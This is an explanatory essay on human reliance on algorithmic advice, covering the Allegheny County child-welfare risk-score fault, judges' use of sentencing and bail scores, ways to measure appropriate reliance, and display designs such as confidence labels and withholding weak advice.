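*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a fault that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, admitted in a tool used by its child welfare hotline. When someone reports suspected neglect, a call worker decides whether to send the case for investigation. Since August 2016, workers have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool scores how likely each child is to be removed from home and how likely each is to be reported again, then shows the highest score. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the case is flagged, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval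 to close it without an investigation.

### How the scores went wrong

When the tool looked up a family's records, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so it could score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. After the county found the fault, the scores were recalculated with the correct data, and the researchers could compare the score each worker saw with the one the tool should have shown.

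A later analysis of 10,946 cases found that the displayed score matched the recalculated score in only 22%. The displayed score was too low in 53% and too high in 24%, usually by a small amount. Some mismatches had a more ordinary cause, such as a later change in the suspected perpetrator. The comparison concerns whether scores were miscalculated, not whether they were mistaken about a particular child.

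*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the workers did not know about the fault, which lasted until February 2019. The case therefore differs from experiments in which people learn that advice is useless.

### What the workers did

They did use the tool. Among cases that should have had a flag, they sent 58% for investigation before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards, while the share for all cases stayed at about 45%.

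But workers also used their own judgment. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the score was too low and about 30% if it was correct or too high. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

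Workers also sent 66% of all flagged cases for investigation, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. The flags support this only weakly, because the later analysis contained just 41 mistaken ones, which gives the 57% a margin of error of about 15 points. The evidence from scores that were too low is much stronger.

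It shows that workers used information besides the score, but not that they ignored the score. A hypothetical worker rates families on the tool's scale, gives the tool's score a weight of 0.3 in her rating, and investigates any family she rates above 15. The tool shows 12 for three families.

| | Score shown | Worker's own view | Final rating | Investigated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A (correct score 12) | 12 | 12 | 12.0 | No |
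| Family B (correct score 18) | 12 | 18 | 16.2 | Yes |
| Family C (correct score 16) | 12 | 16 | 14.8 | No |

Like the staff in Allegheny County, this worker investigates more often when the displayed score is too low. Yet the wrong score lowered her ratings of both B and C, and because of it she did not investigate C. In the records, B looks like a case where she rejected the tool's advice.

### Comparing cases with the same correct score

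To measure how the displayed score influences workers, researchers need to compare equally risky cases that showed different scores. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) came closer to this in a reanalysis of the first study, which compared cases that should have shown the same score. The odds that workers would send a case for investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct.

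A low score can hardly have made workers more worried, so the cases themselves must have differed. The fault did not affect cases at random, and those with understated scores were more likely to lead to services after an investigation. Workers evidently noticed the extra risk in these cases, but that risk would also hide any influence of the low scores, because the two would push decisions in opposite directions.

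The same regression suggests that the display mattered. Among cases that should have had a flag, the odds of an investigation were about 20% lower when the flag was missing, for the same correct score and the same direction of error. Mistaken flags may also have influenced decisions. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high when a case was flagged by mistake (p = 0.02, which missed the researchers' stricter threshold of 0.01), and those investigations were less likely to lead to services. Fogliato and colleagues call this a hint of automation bias, but it could also be a response to the rules, since closing a flagged case required asking a supervisor.

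### Why the workers could correct the scores

A key reason, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues, was that workers could still see the records behind the score. If the tool had missed earlier reports, the worker could find them in the county's database. Workers had also heard the call, which the tool did not use. A call took 25 to 35 minutes to handle, and the score appeared only after the worker had entered the case details, so most workers had probably formed an opinion by then.

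The researchers also stress that many of the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. If that training protected them, newer colleagues should have been worse at compensating for the fault. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing 11 senior workers with 16 who started after the tool's introduction and 49 temporary staff. The newer workers' decisions followed the scores more closely, but they found no evidence that experience affected how well people compensated for wrong scores. Access to the right records may have mattered more than years of practice without a score.

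The tool gave no explanation for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a list of inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but workers might also have trusted the list and stopped checking the database.

### Judges and risk scores

In a similar case from the courts, people rather than software made the errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) of Maryland cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but went along with mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

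Most research on how judges use risk scores concerns scores that worked as intended. In Virginia, people convicted of nonviolent felonies who scored below a cutoff were recommended for an alternative to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges followed this recommendation less than half the time, but it still affected sentencing. Defendants just below the cutoff, who received the recommendation, were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than almost identical defendants just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

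The two groups differed in little besides the recommendation, so this comparison is like showing people a high or a low number at random. It shows that judges can reject most recommendations and still be influenced by them on average. That influence is not evidence of anchoring, because judges had good reason to consider an official recommendation. Judges also had aims the score did not reflect, and were often lenient with young defendants whom the tool rated high-risk. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending.

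Recommendations can change decisions even when they give judges no new information. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes research on bail in Kentucky, where adding recommendations changed judges' decisions although the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. Albright (2023) attributes this to incentives, because a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice may take less of the blame if that person commits a crime. Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

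Elections seem to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal. Their opinion of the algorithm is unlikely to have changed with the election. And when a judge cites a score, it may not have influenced the decision. In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges from four large American criminal courts described citing scores selectively to justify punitive decisions.

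People who override an algorithm have not necessarily spotted an error. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared bail judges' overrides with the algorithm's recommendations. For 90% of judges, overrides made decisions worse, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the one from Allegheny County, because the studies measured different things. The Allegheny County study measured whether people departed from a score more often when it was miscalculated, and the other measured whether departing from a working algorithm produced better decisions. A bail judge who distrusts all scores equally would override many good ones along with the bad ones. The call workers in Allegheny County could also look up the facts the tool had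 got wrong, which is rarely possible in forecasting.

### Caseworkers who decided before seeing the score

Records seldom show what someone thought before seeing the score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap with transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. For each report, the team reviewed the family's history and the new allegations and reached an initial assessment. Some teams, chosen at random, then opened a risk score before making their final decision. This is close to a judge-adviser experiment, with real families and a yes-or-no answer.

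The researchers found only two cases in which the score changed the decision. In both, a team that had planned to take no action saw a high score (16 and 20) and decided that someone should look into the case. Caseworkers ignored mid-range scores, which one caseworker called "useless", and explained away scores that conflicted with their own judgment, but they never questioned a score that matched it.

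Some of the caseworkers' objections were sound. The tool used only historical data, so its scores could not reflect an injury that a child had just suffered. Other objections rested on mistakes about how the tool worked. For example, caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool didn't use criminal records. Nobody had told them that the scores were faulty, and the study did not test whether they dismissed inaccurate scores more readily than accurate ones. Their resistance may have been a general preference for their own judgement.

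Eiermann and colleagues also found no association between scores and final decisions, but their estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with the odds of investigation being about 80% higher when the score is ten points higher, and also with the odds being lower when the score is higher.

One caseworker said of the scores, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think." That may be true of the decisions, but transcripts can't show whether a team that was sure a family was safe became a little less sure after seeing a score of 15. People are also bad at noticing such changes in themselves, if the participants in Glickman and Sharot's dot experiment are typical.

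### What the records leave out

Nobody can calculate a weight on advice from the Allegheny records because they contain no estimate made before the worker saw the score. Decisions from before the tool's introduction could have served as a substitute, but neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault. They therefore couldn't work out which wrong score each of those earlier families would have received, and check how workers treated similar families without seeing it.

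The records also don't show whether workers recognized that a score was faulty. A worker who investigated a family with a low score may have thought the score was wrong, or she may have thought it was right about long-term risk but irrelevant to what she had heard on the phone. Even if she disagreed with the score, she did not necessarily know that it was unreliable.

Daily use of a tool also changes how people judge cases, and this is hard to separate from their response to a single score. In Allegheny County, more than two thirds of the cases that should have shown a flag didn't, yet workers investigated them about as often as those that did. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that staff may have learned from using the tool to pay more attention to the historical warning signs it relied on. If so, the tool influenced their judgement before they saw any score, and comparing correct scores with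 wrong ones would miss that influence. In Virginia, by contrast, judges appeared to use the scores less as the years passed.

The records of outcomes are also incomplete, because social workers only assessed the families that call workers sent to them. The records can't show how many children were in danger in families that had wrongly low scores and were never investigated.

These findings are consistent with the experiments on useless numbers. In those experiments, a number still shifted people's estimates slightly after they had learned it was worthless, whereas the call workers made yes-or-no decisions with a score they believed in. A shift of two points on a 20-point scale would change only the decisions close to the cutoff, like the one about family C.

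The records give a different impression from some of the vignette studies, in which professionals accepted wrong advice about half the time. But the physicians in the chest X-ray experiment had to find the error in the image, while the call workers could find it by opening a file. The difference is better evidence of how easily people can check advice than of whether they can disregard advice they know is bad.

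## What the findings mean for calibrated trust

Designers of automated systems usually aim for calibrated trust, meaning that users trust a system as much as its reliability warrants. Lee and See's 2004 article on trust in automation is the usual reference. This aim rests on the assumption that people who know how reliable a system is will rely on it to the right extent.

People's opinions of an AI only loosely predict how they use its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied on the system more also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.43, so their statements accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and concludes that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. People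 may trust a system mainly because it tends to agree with them, or have to rely on one they distrust.

### What counts as an error

The simplest way to score reliance is to check whether people's final answers agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. About half of the experiments in the review did this. However, this method counts people as relying too much even if they would have given the same wrong answer alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a measure that also uses the person's first answer, and most of the other experiments adopted it.

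| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Simple score | Score of Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Wrongly relied on the AI |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Rightly relied on self |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Wrongly relied on self |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Rightly relied on the AI |
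| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

Calibrated trust can be measured by how often people adopt the AI's correct answer after making a mistake themselves, and how often they keep their own correct answer when the AI is wrong. Reporting both rates makes it easier to see when a remedy reduces one error but increases the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples made people more likely to adopt the AI's correct answers but less likely to keep their own when the AI was wrong.

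Both rates still depend on whether the advice turned out to be correct. The worker who is 55% sure of each answer does best to switch whenever an AI that is right 60% of the time disagrees. That worker would score 100% on adopting the AI's correct answers and 0% on keeping their own, and the 0% would look like a serious failing even though no better policy was available.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from one's own. They divide people's shortfall from the ideal score into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

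Suppose a worker and an AI disagree on 100 cases. The AI is right in 70% of the 60 cases that look ordinary and 30% of the 40 that look unusual. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI only on the 60 ordinary cases and gets 70 of the 100 right. A worker who follows the AI on 60 cases picked at random gets about 51 right. Because this worker relies on the AI as often as the ideal decision-maker does, the whole shortfall of 19 is discrimination loss. A worker who always follows the AI gets 54 right, and that shortfall of 16 is all reliance loss.

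The worker with the right overall level of reliance does worse than the one who copies everything, so calibrating people's general trust may not help much. Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used law school admission questions. Participants followed the AI too often, but this hurt their performance only a little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt it far more. The main calculation exaggerates that second effect because it assumes the ideal decision-maker could have known the outcome of each question, but Guo and colleagues say that a more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

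Their framework covers only a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so it can't be used to assess someone who moves their estimate from 40 coins to 42. For numerical advice, such shifts have to be judged against the benchmark weight.

### When correct beliefs are not enough

Advice with independent errors does no harm until its weight exceeds twice the benchmark, which is 2s² / (s² + a²), where s is the person's typical error and a is the AI's. Suppose a person knows that an AI is poor and tries to ignore it, but a residual pull still gives its advice a weight of k. Setting k equal to the break-even weight and solving for a/s gives the point at which seeing the advice starts to do harm:

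a / s = √((2 − k) / k)

If k is 0.2, this is √(1.8 / 0.2) = √9 = 3. For someone who typically misses by 10 coins, an AI that misses by 30 leaves the mean squared error unchanged at 0.64 × 100 + 0.04 × 900 = 100. If the AI misses by 40, the person's typical error rises to about 11.3 coins. Better information about the AI cannot prevent this, because the person is already trying to give the AI's advice no weight.

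Below that point, the pull can even be useful. If the AI misses by 20 coins, the ideal weight is 0.2, so someone who tries to ignore the AI and fails ends up with the right weight by accident. Someone who knows the ideal weight and aims for it may do worse, because if the pull adds another 0.2, the total is 0.4 and the advice no longer helps.

In general, a person who aims for the benchmark is harmed once k exceeds it, that is, once a/s exceeds √((1 − k) / k). They could correct for this by aiming lower, but only if they knew the size of the pull. Glickman and Sharot's participants seemed unable to tell how much an algorithm had influenced them.

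| Residual pull (k) | Harm starts for someone trying to ignore the AI when its error is | Harm starts for someone aiming for the benchmark when its error is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.2 times their own | 4.4 times their own |
| 0.1 | 4.4 times | 3.0 times |
| 0.2 | 3.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.3 | 2.4 times | 1.5 times |

Shared mistakes lower these thresholds. With k at 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5 between the person's errors and the AI's, advice starts to harm someone who is trying to ignore it when the AI's error is only 1.6 times their own. The thresholds also depend on the user's accuracy. If the errors are uncorrelated, an AI that misses by 35 coins would harm an expert who misses by 10 but help a novice who misses by 20, even if both were trying to ignore it. Random numbers have no threshold because giving them any weight does harm.

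Nobody has measured k well for AI advice. The experiments with useless numbers suggest that it can be above zero, but they did not use an AI's estimate of the thing being judged, and the Olympic and pathology experiments could not separate the pull of the advice from sensible use of it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people worked an AI's judgements into their decisions even when told to ignore them. That result is suggestive, but telling people to ignore advice does not give them a reason to think it is worthless.

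The size of k matters for design. If k is 0.05, users would be better off not seeing an AI's advice only if the AI were more than six times as inaccurate as they are, and few organisations would knowingly deploy such a system. If k is 0.3, many mediocre systems could harm even users who have judged them correctly.

A designer can try to change what people believe about the advice, whether and when they see it, or how well they correct for its influence. By definition, changing beliefs affects only how much people intend to use the advice, not its residual pull.

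### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who record their own answer before seeing the AI's have something to return to. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) tested this by asking people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. The two groups' accuracy did not clearly differ. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people who predicted first followed the AI closer to the right number of times (a lower reliance loss) but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it (a higher discrimination loss).

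Recording an estimate before seeing the advice does not remove the advice's remaining influence either. Participants in judge-adviser experiments always record one first, and those in the experiments by Schultze and colleagues still moved towards advice introduced as useless.

A stricter version shows the AI's answer only if it contradicts the person's. Kokje and colleagues tested this with 86 people, who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. Each person saw 40 pairs without advice, 40 with the AI's answer on screen from the start, and 40 where the AI's answer appeared only if it contradicted the answer they had already given. The AI was right on 37 of each 40. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

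| Wrong answers | When the AI was right (3,182 decisions) | When the AI was wrong (258 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers, before any advice | 338 (10.6%) | 66 (25.6%) |
| Final answers, advice shown only on disagreement | 138 (4.3%) | 97 (37.6%) |
| Final answers, advice shown from the start | 192 (6.0%) | 73 (28.3%) |

Overall accuracy was about the same with both displays, 93.2% when advice appeared only on disagreement and 92.3% when it appeared from the start. But showing advice only on disagreement increased overreliance. People used the AI better when it was right but were misled more often when it was wrong, and both differences were statistically significant.

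Kokje and colleagues attribute the extra mistakes to the 66 cases in which the person's first answer matched the AI's wrong one, so no warning appeared. The new display looks better when they exclude these cases, but the comparison still counts such mistakes for the ordinary display. People who made these mistakes on their own would probably also have made them with the AI's matching answer on screen. The additional harm came from the 31 cases in which people gave up a correct answer after the AI contradicted it. The AI was wrong on only nine photograph pairs, so the size of this effect could be quite different with other pairs.

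This display does not really reduce exposure, because participants knew that silence meant agreement. It also concentrates attention on the cases where the AI is least reliable. The AI was right 92.5% of the time overall, but only 64% of the time when it disagreed with the participant. Someone who applied the overall rate to these disagreements would trust the AI far too much, even though they had judged its overall accuracy correctly.

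In an experiment with 80 participants, Kokje and colleagues also let people choose whether to see the advice. Participants asked for it on 27% of the pairs where they had the choice. Compared with always showing the advice, giving them the choice slightly reduced accuracy when the AI was right (p = 0.049) and did not significantly improve it when the AI was wrong. People followed advice more readily when they had asked for it. They seem to have asked when they were unsure, so they saw the advice mostly when they were easiest to influence. Letting people choose may be sensible when the AI is good, but it does little to protect them from bad advice.

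### More time

If anchoring happens because people stop adjusting too soon, extra time should help them correct for it. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Deciding Fast and Slow* with 47 online workers. For each of 36 students, the workers saw the student's details and an AI's prediction, then said whether the student would pass a class. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. For eight students, the researchers reversed a correct prediction. Workers disagreed with these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. For the other 28 students, they disagreed about 10% of the time however long they had.

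The claim that the AI was 85% accurate was misleading here too, since only 58% of its predictions in the main task were right. Collins again objects to calling it a bias when workers defer to such an AI. He also points out that the effect of time was barely statistically significant and that the researchers did not preregister their analysis. He suspects a mistake in the chart because the 10% figure is so low.

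Another problem is that the reversed predictions are unusually easy to catch, because they are wrong even though the evidence points to the right answer. A real model tends to go wrong when the evidence is misleading, such as when a student with good marks fails. If 58% of the 36 predictions were right, seven of the 28 that were not reversed must have been genuine errors. Workers caught at most about 40% of these, assuming that every disagreement on those 28 fell on a genuine error, and extra time made no visible difference. The experiment therefore shows that time may help people notice advice that contradicts clear evidence, but not that it helps them catch the mistakes an AI would normally make.

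A larger experiment with 479 workers, which used an AI's real errors, supports this reading. Rastogi and colleagues gave one group 25 seconds per case when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. On low-confidence cases that the AI got wrong, this group was right 37.5% of the time, compared with 36.4% for a group that had 18 seconds for every case and 61.8% for people who had 25 seconds and no AI. More time alone barely reduced the loss of accuracy caused by the wrong advice.

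When the advice is good, the main drawback of giving people more time is the time itself. But Rastogi and colleagues also found that the group whose time limits varied followed the AI less often when it was confident. They suggest that longer limits on low-confidence cases made the AI seem worse than it was.

### Forced reflection

Giving people time does not ensure that they use it to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) therefore used a nutrition task to test cognitive forcing functions, changes to a display that make people engage with a question before they accept an answer. According to Kokje and colleagues, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing an AI's explanations immediately. One design made people request the explanation, but the published results combine it with the others, so they don't show whether that design worked.

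These designs work partly by delaying exposure and partly by encouraging correction. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and getting a second opinion among the few approaches that improved appropriate reliance. However, 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used people without relevant expertise, and the benefit may depend on the task. The recent face-matching experiments tested two similar ideas, having people request advice and having them commit to an answer first. Neither improved overall accuracy compared with showing the advice immediately.

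Reflection also helps only if people have something useful to reflect on. Someone who cannot tell whether two photographs show the same man will not find out by thinking harder about the AI's answer. When the advice is good, forcing people to reflect takes effort and may lead them to reject it. In the experiment that showed participants the AI's advice when it disagreed with them, those who had committed to a wrong answer kept it 41% of the time after seeing the AI's correct one.

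### Confidence in the case at hand

An AI can often estimate how likely it is to be right about a particular case. Showing people this estimate changes what they believe about that piece of advice rather than about the system as a whole. It could therefore reduce discrimination loss, which a single accuracy rate can hardly do.

Rastogi and colleagues gave another group in their larger experiment the same time limits and also labelled each prediction as "low" or "high" confidence. On low-confidence cases that the AI got wrong, this group was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the predictions without labels. The labels recovered about a quarter of the accuracy that people lost by seeing the wrong advice. Across all cases, people were right 61.9% of the time with labelled predictions, 61.0% with unlabelled predictions and 61.9% with no AI, so even the labelled predictions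 did not improve overall accuracy over having no AI.

Other tests have been no more encouraging. Raees and Papangelis list displays of an AI's uncertainty among the approaches that had no effect. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* describes an experiment in which 126 people classified images, some of them with explanations and confidence scores. Those who saw both were more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but less likely to adopt a correct answer from the AI. The scores and explanations seem to have made them more sceptical in general, which is a drawback when the advice is good.

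Explanations without confidence scores can have the opposite effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with them (38%) as without them (40%).

Confidence scores also have to be informative. In the face-matching research, 77 people saw the AI's answer. A score for how similar the two faces were appeared either every time or only on request, which made no difference to overall accuracy. When the AI was right, people who asked for the score did worse than people who did not, probably because they asked when they already doubted the answer. People can learn little from a score of 62% if they don't know how often the AI is right at that score.

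### Withholding weak advice

Withholding advice is the only one of these remedies that removes the residual pull whatever its size, because people cannot drift towards a number they never see. It also removes any benefit from the advice, but that loss is small if the AI is poor enough. When an AI's errors are three times as large as the user's and unrelated to them, even ideal use of its advice would reduce the user's typical error by only about 5%. If k might be 0.2 or more, giving up that 5% is a reasonable precaution. When the AI is as accurate as the user, ideal use would reduce the error by 29%, so withholding the advice would be a serious mistake.

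A designer could have an AI withhold its answer only when its confidence is low. In the larger experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, the AI was right 60% of the time overall and 70% when its confidence was high. Cases were split evenly between high and low confidence, so its low-confidence predictions were right about half the time, no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. People saw these predictions labelled "low". Despite the label, when the predictions were wrong, these people answered correctly 43.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for people who saw no prediction.

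That gap doesn't measure residual pull, because a "low" label does not mean that a prediction is worthless, and Rastogi and colleagues had told the workers during training that the AI was 85% accurate. Hiding the predictions would also have kept the AI from correcting mistakes in the other half of these cases. But people who are right more than half the time gain nothing by switching to predictions that are right only half the time, so a designer who knew these figures would have had good reason to hide the low-confidence predictions instead of labelling them.

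An AI system can influence people even when it gives no advice. In the mammography study reported by AuntMinnie, readers caught fewer cancers when the AI had marked nothing, apparently because they took the lack of a mark to mean the image was clear. A system that withholds advice has to show whether a blank means "nothing found" or "no reliable answer".

A designer doesn't need to know k to find out whether withholding advice would help. A hospital or company could hide the AI's advice in a random share of cases at each level of AI confidence, then compare how accurate its staff were with and without it. If staff were more accurate without the advice when the AI's confidence was low, the advice should stay hidden in those cases, whether the harm came from misplaced trust, shared mistakes or a pull that people could not resist.
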